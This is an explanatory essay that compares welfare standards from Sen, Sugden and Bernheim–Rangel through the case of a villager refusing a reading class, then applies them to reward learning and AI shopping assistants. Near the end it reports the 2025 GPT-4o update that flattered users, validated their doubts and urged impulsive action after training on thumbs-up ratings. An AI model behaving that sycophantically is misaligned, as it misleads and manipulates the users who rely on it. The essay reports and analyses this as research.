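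If Asha has only $10, her exclusion no longer counts against the ban. The teacher can already sell the same place to a man for $100, so teaching her for $10 is a dominated option. A neighbour's gift of $90 wouldn't change this, because giving money away is a dominated option too. The ban would still fail the test because it excludes women who can afford the course. But if the law let everyone take the course, the market would pass even though Asha still couldn't afford it. A missing option counts only if other people could have supplied it in an exchange that left none of them with a dominated option.

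Under a capability standard, Asha is deprived whether a law or a lack of money stops her from learning to read. In both cases, she cannot read a contract or a medicine label, and she has no real chance to learn.

The free class is a harder case for a capability theorist. Asha lacks the capability to read today, but she may have the capability to learn. If she does, she resembles the person who fasts, and her deprivation lies in the past. Whether she does depends partly on what would happen if she went. If her neighbours would shun her, or her husband would turn her out of the house, she has no real opportunity to learn, even though the class is free. The Opportunity Criterion takes no account of such threats, because neighbours who shun her aren't refusing to trade with her.

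In every row of the following table, Asha would turn down a place if someone offered it:

| Asha's situation | P* | Purification | Opportunity Criterion | Capability standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The law bars women, and she has $150 | No loss to her | No loss to her | Fails | Deprivation |
| The law admits women, but she has only $10 | No loss to her | No loss to her | Passes | Deprivation |
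| The class is free, and she understands what it offers | Better off at home | Better off at home | Passes | Depends on whether she could really go |
| The class is free, but she underestimates what reading is worth to her | No ranking, once the economist excludes her refusals | Better off studying | Passes | Depends on whether she could really go, and on what she has had a chance to find out |

### Information, options, judges and shares

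The verdicts differ because the standards use different information, count different options, let different people decide and treat distribution differently.

| | P* | Purification | Opportunity Criterion | Capability standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Choices, and evidence of misunderstanding | Choices, and a model of the errors in them | What people own, and which exchanges the rules allow | What a person can do and be, given her money, body and surroundings |
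| Options that count | Those she would choose | Those she would choose without error | Those that people could exchange with one another | Those that people have reason to value |
| Who decides | The person, after an economist has picked the choices that count | An economist, on the person's behalf | The person | The public, or a list in the constitution, and then the person |
| Distribution | No view beyond efficiency | No view until somebody adds weights | Takes what people own as given | Compares people directly, but needs a further rule for sharing |

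According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*, Sen objects that rival standards concentrate on the wrong things and use too little information. One of his examples shows how little we can learn from choices alone. A dinner guest takes an apple when the basket holds two, but leaves it when it is the last one, because she doesn't want to look greedy. P* can't rank having an apple against going without, since she has chosen each when the other was available. By Bernheim and Rangel's own test, the risk of looking greedy belongs to the frame, because nobody would think her greedy if a planner handed her the apple. That counts against removing the conflict by redescribing the option as "taking the last apple". Anyone who knows her reason can see that she would like the apple and that she hasn't contradicted herself. Ostapiuk quotes Sen's view that nobody can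 tell whether a person is failing "without knowing what he is trying to do".

Consistent choices can mislead in the same way. Sen distinguishes sympathy, where helping others makes you feel better, from commitment, where you act because you think it right, even if it leaves you worse off. Perhaps Asha would enjoy the class but believes she should spend her evenings with her sick mother. P* would then rank studying as worse for her, although she stays at home for her mother's sake, not her own. Sen would separately record how well she could live and how far she can pursue the goals she considers important, whether or not they benefit her.

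Sen and Sugden both value options that a person doesn't take, which puts them closer to each other here than to the other two standards. They disagree about which options matter. When each of two menus has something the other lacks, Sugden doesn't try to say which offers more opportunity, but a capability theorist often can. If the village shop adds a fourth brand of soap and the school closes, a capability theorist can say that Asha's neighbours have lost more than they have gained, because education matters more than another soap. The capability approach handles such cases better than Sugden's, but only by relying on somebody's judgement that education matters more.

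The standards differ most over distribution. Suppose Asha changes her mind and desperately wants to learn, but has only $10 to spend. An analyst who adds up what people would pay will count her wish for less than a rich man's mild interest in golf lessons, even after correcting everyone's mistakes. The analyst could give poor people's dollars more weight, but evidence about choices can't determine how much more.

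Sen gives a more extreme example, pointing out that large famines can occur without anyone violating property rights. If food prices double, labourers may own nothing that a grain merchant would accept for enough food to live on. Even then, the market can pass Sugden's strong test, as it would if Ruth owned all the apples and all the money.

A capability standard does count the famine as a failure, because it compares what different people are able to do. But it doesn't settle how to share resources. In 1980 Sen proposed equalising basic capabilities, which he later described as the ability to achieve certain crucial functionings "up to certain levels". A village that can afford either ten places in the evening class or a ramp for one child in a wheelchair needs another rule to choose between them.

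### Who says what there is reason to value?

Sen often describes capability as the freedom to live in ways that people have reason to value. Ostapiuk takes three readings of that phrase from the philosophers Serene Khader and Stacy Kosko, each with different implications for Asha. If each person decides for herself what she has reason to value, Asha has decided against reading. If the test is what she would value after reflecting or taking part in public discussion, the answer is open until that reflection or discussion takes place. If some things are valuable whatever anyone thinks of them, and education is one, she lacks something important even if she never comes to want it.

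In 2006 Sugden criticised the phrase in an article comparing Sen with Mill. He argued that both writers consider freedom an important part of well-being and know that desires can adapt to poor conditions, so neither can assume that people always want what is good for them. Mill would leave each person free to act on whatever desires she has, as long as the initial distribution of resources is fair. Sen values her freedom to choose what she has reason to desire, and leaves it to democratic politics to judge what that is. Sugden sided with Mill because he feared that once society or its experts had decided which desires were reasonable, they might restrict people who acted on others. *Sugden's Critique of the Capability Approach* (Qizilbash, 2011) recounts that Sugden cited Nussbaum's work as evidence.

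Sen (2006), in *Reason, Freedom and Well-being*, complained that he had been seriously misinterpreted. His defence, as Ostapiuk sets it out, is that he has never offered a definite list of functionings, so nobody can accuse him of prescribing one way to live, and that he is concerned with what people are free to do. A society that follows him therefore gives Asha the chance to read without making her do so.

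Sen also argued that Mill is a less reliable defender of liberty than he seems. Sen calls a judgement basic if no change in the facts would make a person give it up, and non-basic if it depends on the facts. Mill was a utilitarian, for whom happiness is what ultimately matters, and his support for freedom was largely non-basic because it rested on his belief that freedom makes people happier. If a study showed that the women of Asha's village were happier when their husbands decided everything, a follower of Mill would have to reconsider whether the women should be free to decide for themselves. Sen wouldn't, because he values freedom for its own sake.

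This is a good argument against Mill but not against Sugden. Qizilbash shows that Sugden has dropped the parts of Mill's theory that Sen finds fragile, including the idea that welfare is the only thing to aim for. Sugden recommends opportunity because he thinks people want it for themselves, and a study of happiness in the village wouldn't refute that.

The philosopher Ian Carter has also pointed out a gap in Sen's own defence. Even if the only functionings worth promoting are those people choose freely, a government could still restrict choices now to get more freely chosen functionings later. It might fine Asha for missing classes during the first year, on the grounds that afterwards she will read because she wants to.

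Whether Sugden's objection succeeds therefore depends on how much else Sen's approach includes. Qizilbash concludes that it succeeds against a narrow reading, but that Sen is also a critic of that reading because it leaves too little room for liberty. The objection has less force against a broad reading. Baujard and Gilardone (2015), in *Sen is not a capability theorist*, also challenge the standard account, in which Sen simply replaces utility with capability as the thing to measure. The fine might be justified if a capability score were all that mattered. But if Asha's liberty matters as well, a council can decide that reading is valuable, pay for the class and leave her alone. People often make this kind of distinction, for instance when they disapprove of smoking but would vote against banning it.

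Qizilbash finds that the objection is weaker against Nussbaum than against Sen in one important respect, even though she has a list and he doesn't. Nussbaum follows Mill in letting people act on whatever desires they have if they don't harm others, which partly answers Sugden's main complaint. A government must make everything on the list available to Asha, but she may ignore all of it. Both Nussbaum and Sen still recognise that officials could apply their ideas in illiberal ways, the danger that worried Sugden.

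Ostapiuk argues that public discussion offers only limited protection against that danger. A majority can be intolerant, and its views may have adapted to the same customs. In Asha's village, the people who speak at meetings may be the fathers who took their daughters out of school. If they agree that women have no reason to read, a standard based on their agreement would miss the deprivation Sen wants it to find. Nussbaum's fixed list avoids this problem, but the village then has to accept a judgement from outside.

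Mill's alternative still requires some collective judgement, because somebody has to decide what a fair initial distribution includes. Asha may have started with her fair share if it includes only money and land, but not if it includes an education. Mill argued in *On Liberty* that the state should require every child to receive one. He also didn't take people's satisfaction with their lives at face value. *Capability, Happiness and Adaptation in Sen and J. S. Mill* (2006) describes how he separated contentment from happiness, which for him involved exercising one's higher faculties. Asha could be content in Mill's sense without being happy. Sugden and Sen still disagree, mostly about whether society should go on judging which options matter for adults who have had a fair start.

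### Being in charge of the choice

Suppose the college enrolled Asha, sent a car every evening and had an official decide which books she read. She would learn to read but have little control over how. Sen separates the opportunity aspect of freedom, which concerns what a person can achieve, from its process aspect, which concerns whether she decides for herself and whether others interfere. His example is someone who insists on speaking at a meeting, although she knows somebody else would put her case better, because she cares about taking part as well as about the result.

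The philosopher Philip Pettit imagines an oil-rich ruler who supplies his subjects with food and excellent teachers. They are well fed and well educated only because they are lucky to have this ruler, so Pettit denies that they have the corresponding capabilities. Sen imagines an unconscious patient whose doctor follows her known wishes about treatment, even though the doctor believes this lowers her chances of recovery, and he thinks the doctor has respected her liberty. A physician who corrected a patient's answers by calculation, and operated where she would have refused, would not respect her liberty in this sense.

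Process freedom can't always require an active choice. The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that Sen's view was too "athletic", because people benefit from living where there is no malaria without doing anything themselves. Sen agrees that such benefits count, and argues that public action can respect what people would want even if nobody asks them. But Ostapiuk warns that the same reasoning could justify a good deal of paternalism. A government could ban smoking at work because most people would prefer clean air, and say it had made them freer, although smokers have lost an option.

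Several critics have used the idea of process freedom against Sugden. A long menu can leave people feeling less in control if they can't compare the options or if the display determines what they choose. *Taking psychology seriously* calls the Opportunity Criterion a step in the right direction but insufficient. It draws on self-determination theory, a theory of motivation developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, which holds that people need to feel that their actions are their own and that they are competent at what they do. A larger menu doesn't guarantee either feeling. On this view, people also need agentic capabilities, such as the ability to imagine using an option and judge whether it fits the life they want.

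Asha's case illustrates the objection. The college has given her a new option, but she has never seen a woman study and can't picture what she would do with a book. Schooling is one of the usual ways to acquire the abilities that would help her consider the offer, so the people with the most to gain from a new option may be the least prepared to assess it.

Sugden agrees that a sense of competence and autonomy contributes a great deal to most people's well-being, but denies that his criterion should therefore include it. He sees opportunity as the range of options from which people choose how to pursue whatever matters to them, which may include agency, rather than as one component of a good life alongside agency and health. Someone who wants to feel more in charge of her life can choose a more challenging and interesting job over one that pays more, or enrol on an adult education course.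 An economist who ranked agency above pay would be making that choice for her.

He also has a less demanding idea of autonomy than his critics. He thinks a person is autonomous if she feels in control of what she does, even if she never steps back and endorses her preferences. In his view, a choice that depends on the display is just as much her own, because ordinary human psychology governs all her choices. Asha feels fully in control when she says no to the class, so she is autonomous by this standard. Sen would want to know whether she has had the chance to question the customs she grew up with.

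Sugden's answer works well for an adult deciding between two jobs, but it is less convincing for abilities that people acquire before they are old enough to choose for themselves. Asha could not have enrolled on a course to improve her sense of agency when she was eight, and by 35 she doesn't want to. Telling her that agency is available if she wants it assumes that she has had a reasonable chance to find out whether she does.

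Sugden grants that one person's new opportunities might directly affect other people's sense of agency without changing what they can buy or sell, but he admits that his book doesn't consider this possibility. For example, customers of a new hypermarket might pick up tastes there that then spread to their neighbours. Custom seems to have influenced Asha in much the same way. Her parents' and neighbours' beliefs about women shaped what she wants, and a list of the exchanges open to her wouldn't show that influence.

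### Capability theory and the nudge

Sen and the supporters of nudging both deny that a person's choices settle what is good for her, and ask instead what she would have reason to choose. Ostapiuk therefore calls the capability approach and libertarian paternalism "more friends than foes", while admitting that Sen would almost certainly disagree. Both approaches give weight to people's preferences about their own desires, such as a smoker's wish not to want cigarettes. They also leave people free to refuse, and could support measures that inform people or improve their ability to decide, such as teaching patients to understand medical statistics.

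Libertarian paternalists tend to treat inconsistency as a sign of error, and they rely on experts to work out what people would choose without their biases. Sen first looks for the reason behind the inconsistency, as with the last apple, and relies on public discussion rather than experts. Libertarian paternalists also focus mostly on outcomes. Sunstein compares a helpful nudge to a GPS device, which suits drivers who want to arrive as soon as possible, but some people enjoy finding their own way. Ostapiuk concludes that paternalism is the norm in libertarian paternalism but only an exception in the capability approach.

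Libertarian paternalists and capability theorists agree most closely on questions such as how to help people who already want better health or more savings. They disagree about Asha. If the college enrols her by default, she takes her name off the list, and nothing she says about her own goals gives the college a reason to try a stronger nudge. A libertarian paternalist who keeps to the phrase "as judged by themselves" has to stop there. Declaring that education is good for her anyway would mean adopting an objective standard like the ones capability theorists argue about, probably without their public discussion. Capability theorists would also put less effort into changing her decision about this class and more into changing the circumstances around it, for instance by making sure that girls now stay at school and that women can go out in the evening without fear.

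### Incoherence and adaptation

Incoherence and adaptation are different failures, and a method that deals with one may do nothing about the other. Joe's choices are inconsistent even though nothing has deprived him of cake or fruit, and making them consistent wouldn't show that he had formed his preferences freely. Asha has been short of options all her life, yet her choices are consistent. Giving her more options wouldn't make her less consistent, and might not change what she picks.

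The two can also occur together. Suppose Asha starts saying yes to the class when her sister asks, and no when her husband is in the room. Her choices now conflict, so P* stops ranking home above study. This is a setback for an economist who wants a complete ranking, but to someone worried about adaptation it may be the first sign that her old preference is weakening. An economist who treated the rare yes as a mistake and relied on her usual answer would discard the most informative choice she has made. But she may have said yes only to please her sister, and her choices alone wouldn't show which explanation was right.

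Despite these differences, supporters of all four standards could agree on a lot in practice. None of them has to treat inconsistency as proof that a person is irrational, although many who purify preferences do. Bernheim, Sen and Sugden all reject that inference. All four standards would allow the college to tell Asha truthfully what the workshop pays. Nobody would defend the law against teaching women, although the reasons would differ. Supporters of P* and purification would count the women who want to study and can't, Sugden would count every woman who could make a deal with the teacher, and a capability theorist would count every woman who cannot learn. An offer that Asha is free to refuse without loss does her no harm by any of these standards.

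The criteria and capability standards disagree once somebody has to pay for the class. Sugden would have the people who benefit from it share its cost, and Asha doesn't think she would benefit. Perhaps the workshop would contribute because it needs workers who can read. If it didn't, and nobody came to the class for a year, P* would give the village no reason to keep it open for her. Purification would give the village a reason only if she had misunderstood the offer. A capability theorist would want to know why nobody came, and might ask the village to go on paying in the meantime.

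## What can an AI system learn about welfare from observed choices?

Suppose a developer trains an AI assistant on the choices of everyone in Asha's village, and someone asks it whether Asha would be better off in the evening class. The records include her refusals but nothing about the school she left at age eight. The assistant must base any conclusion about her welfare on the villagers' choices and the developer's assumptions about how choices relate to value.

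### Fitting scores to choices

A reward model gives each option a score. Developers usually fit it to comparisons, in which a person sees two options, often two answers from a chatbot, and picks the better one. In the standard formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of choosing *x* over *y* rises with the difference between their scores, *r*(*x*) and *r*(*y*):

Pr(*x* over *y*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*))</sup>)

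If two options have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. If one scores 1 point higher, its chance is 73%, and if it scores 2 points higher, its chance is 88%. Adding ten to every score leaves these probabilities the same, because they depend only on the gaps between scores. To fit the model, a computer adjusts the scores until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. With only two options, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of the odds, so if people choose *x* four times as often as *y*, the gap is ln 4, or about 1.39.

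The developer then trains the AI system to produce outputs that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Some newer methods train the system directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Rawat (2026) points out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that these methods still depend on the same link between choices and scores.

Economists have used this formula since the 1970s to estimate people's preferences from their purchases. A related method in computer science, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a person's goals from a sequence of actions. Rawat and Rust (2026) show in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the two fields independently arrived at nearly the same mathematics. The largest published application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers trade off traffic,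 distance, hills, safety and scenery. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%.

### One score for two times of day

The formula gives each option one score, which causes trouble when choices depend on the frame. Imagine somebody who picks an apple over chocolate 80% of the time at midday but only 30% of the time in late afternoon, much like the office workers in Amsterdam. The fitted gap depends on which records the developer happens to have:

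| Records | Share choosing the apple | Apple's score minus chocolate's |
|---|---|---|
| Midday only | 80% | 1.39 |
| Late afternoon only | 30% | −0.85 |
| Equal numbers of each | 55% | 0.20 |
| Four late-afternoon choices for each midday one | 40% | −0.41 |

With equal numbers of midday and later records, the model implies that she slightly prefers apples at all times. But she strongly prefers apples at midday and clearly prefers chocolate later, so the figure of 0.20 describes neither situation. If fewer than 40% of the records came from midday, the model would rank chocolate first.

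Training can then make the system act on this slight preference almost every time. The standard method multiplies the odds that the system offers an apple by e<sup>gap/λ</sup>, where λ is the strength of the penalty for changing its behaviour. If the system starts out offering each snack half the time, it ends up offering apples 88% of the time when λ is 0.1 and 98% of the time when λ is 0.05. She would then get an apple on almost every late afternoon, even though she would have chosen chocolate seven times out of ten.

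The developer could add the time of day to the model, which would then learn both gaps and predict her choices much better. But if she orders at midday for delivery at four o'clock, the developer still has to decide which gap to use. Bernheim and Rangel's planner faces the same decision about which features belong to the option and which to the frame.

The arithmetic is the same if the 80% and the 30% come from two different people. Rawat warns that a single score fitted to many people's comparisons contains a hidden rule for weighing those people against one another. That rule depends on whom the developer recruited and how many comparisons each person made.

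### Is the randomness a mistake?

The pooled model gives apples a higher score than chocolate, yet this person picks chocolate 45% of the time. The formula accounts for this by making choice partly random. If the scores measure what the snacks are worth to her, she makes a mistake each time she picks chocolate, and a system that always gave her apples would be correcting those mistakes.

This is already a form of preference purification, with the scores as her latent preference. It uses a very simple model of error, in which slips are random and become more common as the options get closer in value. Hunger doesn't fit this model, because it pushes people towards the more filling snack every time.

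Economists who use the formula usually interpret the randomness differently. As Rawat and Rust explain, they assume that a person picks what is best for her on each occasion, but for reasons the researcher can't fully observe. Perhaps she had fruit for breakfast on the days she takes chocolate. Both interpretations fit the records equally well, but they have opposite implications for a system that could choose on her behalf. If chocolate is worth 0 on average and an apple 0.20, the average value to her is:

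| | She chooses | The system always gives her an apple |
|---|---|---|
| Her chocolates are slips | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Her chocolates have reasons the researcher can't see | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The 0.11 is 55% of 0.20, because on this view she gains nothing from the chocolates. The 0.80 comes from the economists' formula for the expected value of the best option, ln(e<sup>0.20</sup> + e<sup>0</sup>), and is higher because she takes each snack on the days when it suits her. So the same choices imply that the system should take over if they contain slips and leave her alone if they don't.

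### Close calls and hidden differences

A nearly even split between two options can also arise because people overlook what separates them. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, replaces the score gap in the formula with

habit + attention × real difference,

where the real difference is how much better one option would seem after careful thought, and habit covers influences such as the order of the answers or their length. Suppose 55% of people prefer one chatbot answer to another, so that the fitted gap is 0.2. At least three explanations fit:

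| | Habit | Attention | Real difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answers are almost equally good | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| One is much better, but few people notice why | 0 | 0.05 | 4 |
| They are equally good, but people favour the longer one | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |

Xing proves that comparisons alone cannot separate these explanations, because for any proposed scores, some pattern of habits would make them fit the data perfectly. Even without habit, inattention increases the number of comparisons needed to find out which answer is better. That number rises with the inverse square of attention, so attention of 0.05 requires about 400 times as many comparisons as full attention.

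Uneven attention can even reverse a ranking. Suppose A is really better than B, and B better than C. People choose A over B 55% of the time, A over C 55% of the time, and B over C 73% of the time, because C's flaw is obvious only beside B. Most people choose the better option in each pair. But if the three pairs are equally common in the data, the model's best-fitting scores are roughly 0.5 for A, 0.6 for B and 0 for C. B ranks first because people chose it over C so often.

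Xing looked for such patterns in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different language models. In 15,001 votes on 32 models, 4.2% of the variation was circular, meaning that no set of scores could reproduce it. Chance alone would produce about 2.5%. The excess is probably real, but it is small, and a single score per model lost little information. It may also be unrelated to attention, since combining votes from different people on different questions can create circular patterns too.

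### Can behaviour separate goals from errors?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that even a more powerful system could not learn both a person's goals and their errors from behaviour alone if a developer specified neither. This holds even if the system already knows what the person would do in every possible situation. It would still have to split that behaviour into a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all of the person's biases.

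Any reward function at all can fit, given a suitable planner. Joe, who takes whichever of the cake and the fruit is at the front of the counter, might be any of the following:

| What Joe wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| Fruit | Sensibly, except when the cake is at the front |
| Cake | Sensibly, except when the fruit is at the front |
| To do exactly what he does in each situation | Perfectly |
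| Nothing | Mechanically, by taking whatever is at the front |
| To avoid fruit | By working against his own aim, except when the cake is at the front |

The last three are absurd, and scientists usually deal with absurd explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce everything Joe does. A program for "Joe wants to do exactly what he does" needs that information and hardly anything else, so it is about as short as possible, and a program for "Joe wants nothing" is nearly as short.

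A sensible explanation probably takes a longer program, because it must also specify how strong each bias is. For example, thinking of an irrelevant number first seems to shift people's offers more for chocolate than for wine. Describing a Joe who works against himself means reversing both his aims and his method, which adds almost nothing to the program, so we can't use simplicity to tell what Joe wants from its exact opposite.

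The part about sensible explanations is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with the long history of failed attempts to find a simple theory of human rationality. They also have to assume a reasonable programming language, because the lengths depend on which one is used. But the proof that any reward function can fit needs neither assumption. It implies that whatever a system does when it acts on its guess, some goals that fit all of Joe's behaviour would make the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

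Economists already knew a milder version of the problem. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces it to John Rust (1994) and to Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar (2002), who found that behaviour doesn't determine rewards even when people make no systematic errors. If a man walks to the bakery every morning and eats a roll there, he may value the roll highly, or he may value it a little less and also enjoy arriving. Watching the same person in different surroundings can often settle such questions, but it can't settle what Joe wants, because each explanation in the table already covers every situation he could be in.

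Bernheim's five readings of present bias are closer to Joe's case, since they predict the same choices but have different implications for welfare. All five are plausible, though, whereas nobody believes that Joe is trying to avoid fruit and failing. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people judge one another's goals and mistakes and often agree, so people must share some assumptions that they didn't get from observation. The paper calls these normative assumptions, and a developer could try to build them into an AI system.

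That would rule out the absurd explanations. It would also let a system recognise that a tourist who steps in front of a London bus is making a mistake, because nearly everyone agrees that it is one. It would help much less with the choices in the first two rows of the table, or with the student and her mug, because people disagree about whether those choices are mistakes.

### Better models of human error

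Later research has mostly studied how much harm a wrong model of people's errors does. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with known biases and tried to infer their goals. The biases sometimes made this harder and sometimes easier, but wrongly assuming that the errors were random did far more damage than the biases did. One simulated person could see only a few steps ahead, so they missed a distant reward and headed for a nearby one. A system that assumed random errors concluded that the distant reward couldn't be worth much more than the nearby one.

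Developers can describe such biases by hand or try to learn them from data. Skalse and Abate (2024) review attempts at both in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the biases first and then the goals, but ran into serious practical difficulties. Skalse and Abate expect that no model of human behaviour will ever be completely accurate, so it matters whether a small error in the model leads to only a small error in the inferred goals.

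Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a tiny error in a model of human behaviour can produce a huge error in the inferred goals. But the proof relies on constructing a person whose behaviour departs from the model at exactly the moments the system observes. Under a further condition, the expected error in the goals is at most proportional to the error in the model. Roughly, the condition is that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never causes a switch to vanilla. Some simple navigation problems break this condition, but it held for many of the biases they simulated. Small errors in the model also did little harm when they used recordings of real people playing the game Lunar Lander.

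This is encouraging for a developer whose model of error is roughly right. It doesn't help the developer decide whether Joe wants fruit or cake, because Hong and colleagues assume from the start that the correct model would identify a single set of goals. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) returns to the question of whether behaviour can reveal a person's bias at all. It notes that developers often treat biased judgements as a flaw in the data, to be fixed by better auditing and collection.

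### Stating preferences or showing them

If choices are ambiguous, a system could ask people what they want instead. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested whether an AI system learns more from people's choices or from their written instructions. Their 267 American participants chose between 13 pairs of lotteries, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose between similar lotteries for them. Real money depended on how well the agent did this. Each participant then made 13 new choices, without being told that the researchers would compare them with the agents' predictions.

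The researchers gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 the person's earlier choices and another copy the written instructions:

| Information available | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Written instructions | 71% |
| Thirteen earlier choices | 74% |
| Thirteen earlier choices, using a standard economic model | 75% |

The economic model in the last row was expected utility theory with random errors, and its lead over the AI agent could easily be due to chance. Two well-chosen earlier choices were enough to match the written instructions. Both agents were right at least 95% of the time on easy questions, such as those where one lottery was better in every respect, but neither was right more than 70% of the time on the others.

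The instructions probably did worse because people found them hard to write. When the researchers had Claude write instructions based on a participant's 13 choices, an agent following them was right 73% of the time, about as often as an agent given the choices. Claude's instructions were more than six times as long as the participants' own. But Claude saw only the participant's choices, so its instructions describe how people had chosen. A participant might instead have written down how she wanted to choose. If she then chose differently, the experiment would count the mismatch against her instructions.

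Earlier choices were the better guide for 46% of participants and instructions for 28%, with a tie for the rest. Some of the lotteries tested for Allais-type inconsistencies, and a participant could show up to four. Among people who showed none, the two agents did about equally well. Each additional inconsistency went with a drop of 2.6 percentage points for the agent with the choices and 4.1 points for the agent with the instructions. Ellis and Huang suggest that the preferences of people with more inconsistencies have more dimensions and are therefore harder to put into words.

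When participants had to pick one agent to act for them, only 56% of those for whom the choice made a difference picked the more accurate one, which is not clearly better than chance. When an agent had both kinds of information and they pointed to different lotteries, its decision depended partly on the AI model. Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time, compared with 49% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

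### Why a correct prediction may not help

Ellis and Huang score an agent by whether it matches what the person later chooses. This is a sensible test of communication, but an agent can pass it by repeating the person's mistake. Many people in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment changed their lottery choices once they saw that those choices contradicted a rule they had endorsed. An agent that had perfectly predicted their original choices would have given them lotteries they no longer wanted. Similarly, an agent that perfectly predicted the choice of the household with the confusing electricity tariffs would sign the household up for the $60 tariff.

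A high score also doesn't mean that the person's choices are a good guide to her interests. Asha is the easiest person in the village to predict because she always says no. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that people's true preferences may be unclear when what they say differs from what they do, for instance because of present bias.

An agent that has always agreed with someone may also disagree with her when new options appear. Kops and Tsakas (2026), in *Choice via AI*, model an AI system that picks the best option from a menu it may have misread. For example, a system asked for the most interesting economics paper on a subject might recommend one from a political science journal. They show that a system's recommendations can all suit a person even though its underlying ranking differs from hers. In one of their examples, the recommendations reveal that the system ranks *x* above *y*, but *z*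 could be anywhere in its ranking.

### Clicks and thumbs

Social media companies have long ranked posts using records of what users click, share and like. In 2025, Smitha Milli and colleagues published an audit comparing Twitter's feed with one that showed the newest posts first. Ranking by engagement gave users more angry posts and more hostility towards the other political side. Users said these posts made them feel worse about that side, and they didn't prefer the political posts the ranking had selected. Ranking posts by what users said they wanted reduced the anger and hostility, but stated preferences were also an imperfect guide, since this ranking may have shown people more of what they already agreed with.

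Chatbots collect more deliberate feedback, since users can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

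The GPT-4o update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that trained the model. OpenAI believes these ratings probably made the model more flattering, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The ratings had looked like an improvement because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. OpenAI also believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Several things changed at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, so nobody can say how much of the flattery came from the feedback. The company's first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

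Before the release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the pre-release tests measured flattery, so they had no measurement to confirm this. OpenAI relied on the users' reactions and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision and said it was responsible for interpreting such feedback correctly.

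## Which standard could guide an AI system trained on human choices?

Suppose Mina buys her food through an AI assistant, and everything she orders arrives at four o'clock the next day. When she orders a snack at midday, she picks an apple over chocolate 80% of the time. In late afternoon, when she is hungrier, she picks the apple only 30% of the time. One day she is stuck in meetings and tells the assistant to order her a snack, without saying which. The assistant's developer needs a rule for such requests, and each of the four standards suggests a different one.

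### Four rules for one snack

An assistant that follows P* acts only where Mina's choices agree. If she has chosen oat milk over cow's milk at every hour of the day, it orders oat milk. Her snack choices conflict, so it asks her or leaves the snack off the order. Asking may not help much, because she will probably want the apple if it asks at noon and the chocolate if it asks at five.

Mistakes complicate even the milk example. Suppose Mina has a 1% chance of tapping cow's milk by accident in each order. One such purchase would cancel the ranking, and after 300 orders there is a 95% chance that she has made at least one. The developer could tell the assistant to ignore rare exceptions, but would then have to decide how rare they must be.

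An assistant that purifies her preferences needs a model of her errors. If the model treats hunger at the time of ordering as the error, it implies that she really prefers the apple. If the error is instead that at midday she underestimates how hungry she will be at four the next day, the model implies that she really prefers the chocolate. Both models fit her orders, since the assistant can't separate her goals from her errors using her behaviour alone. It has better grounds for correcting her if she orders twelve kilos of bananas when she has only ever bought six bananas at a time.

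Sugden's criterion judges the rules of an economy, so it has to be adapted for an assistant. The nearest equivalent rule is that the assistant should never obstruct a purchase that Mina and a seller might both want. It keeps the apple and the chocolate equally easy to reach, and doesn't hide a cheaper shop because another one pays it a commission. It needs no record of what she bought before. But the assistant has to list one of the snacks first, and the rule doesn't determine which.

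A capability standard is of little use in judging a single snack if Mina is well fed. It is more useful if her orders regularly use up her food money by the twentieth of the month, or if she has handed over so much of the shopping that she no longer knows what she spends. An assistant following this standard would protect basic functionings, such as being nourished, and her ability to reflect on her choices and change them. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) proposes ways to measure that ability. By its criteria, an assistant can complete a task and still fail its user if it hides an important trade-off, pressures her, makes a serious decision hard to reverse or does her reasoning for her. The required checks depend on the stakes, so a scheduling assistant would need strong safeguards for consent and reversibility but only a light check on whether its user's abilities are growing.

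| Rule | Data it needs | Who draws the lines | Where it is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| P* | Her orders, with the time and screen layout for each | The developer decides what counts as a frame | On the apple and the chocolate |
| Purification | Her orders, and evidence of what distorts them | The developer or an expert labels the errors | Where nobody has a credible model of the error |
| Opportunity | Stock, prices and sellers | The developer decides what counts as easy to reach | On what to send when she doesn't choose |
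| Capability | Her budget, health and household | The public, a constitution or, in practice, the company | On most choices between snacks |

The capability rule requires the most sensitive information. Mina may reasonably not want her grocer to know about her health, even if the assistant then can't tell when she needs help.

### When the assistant changes what she orders

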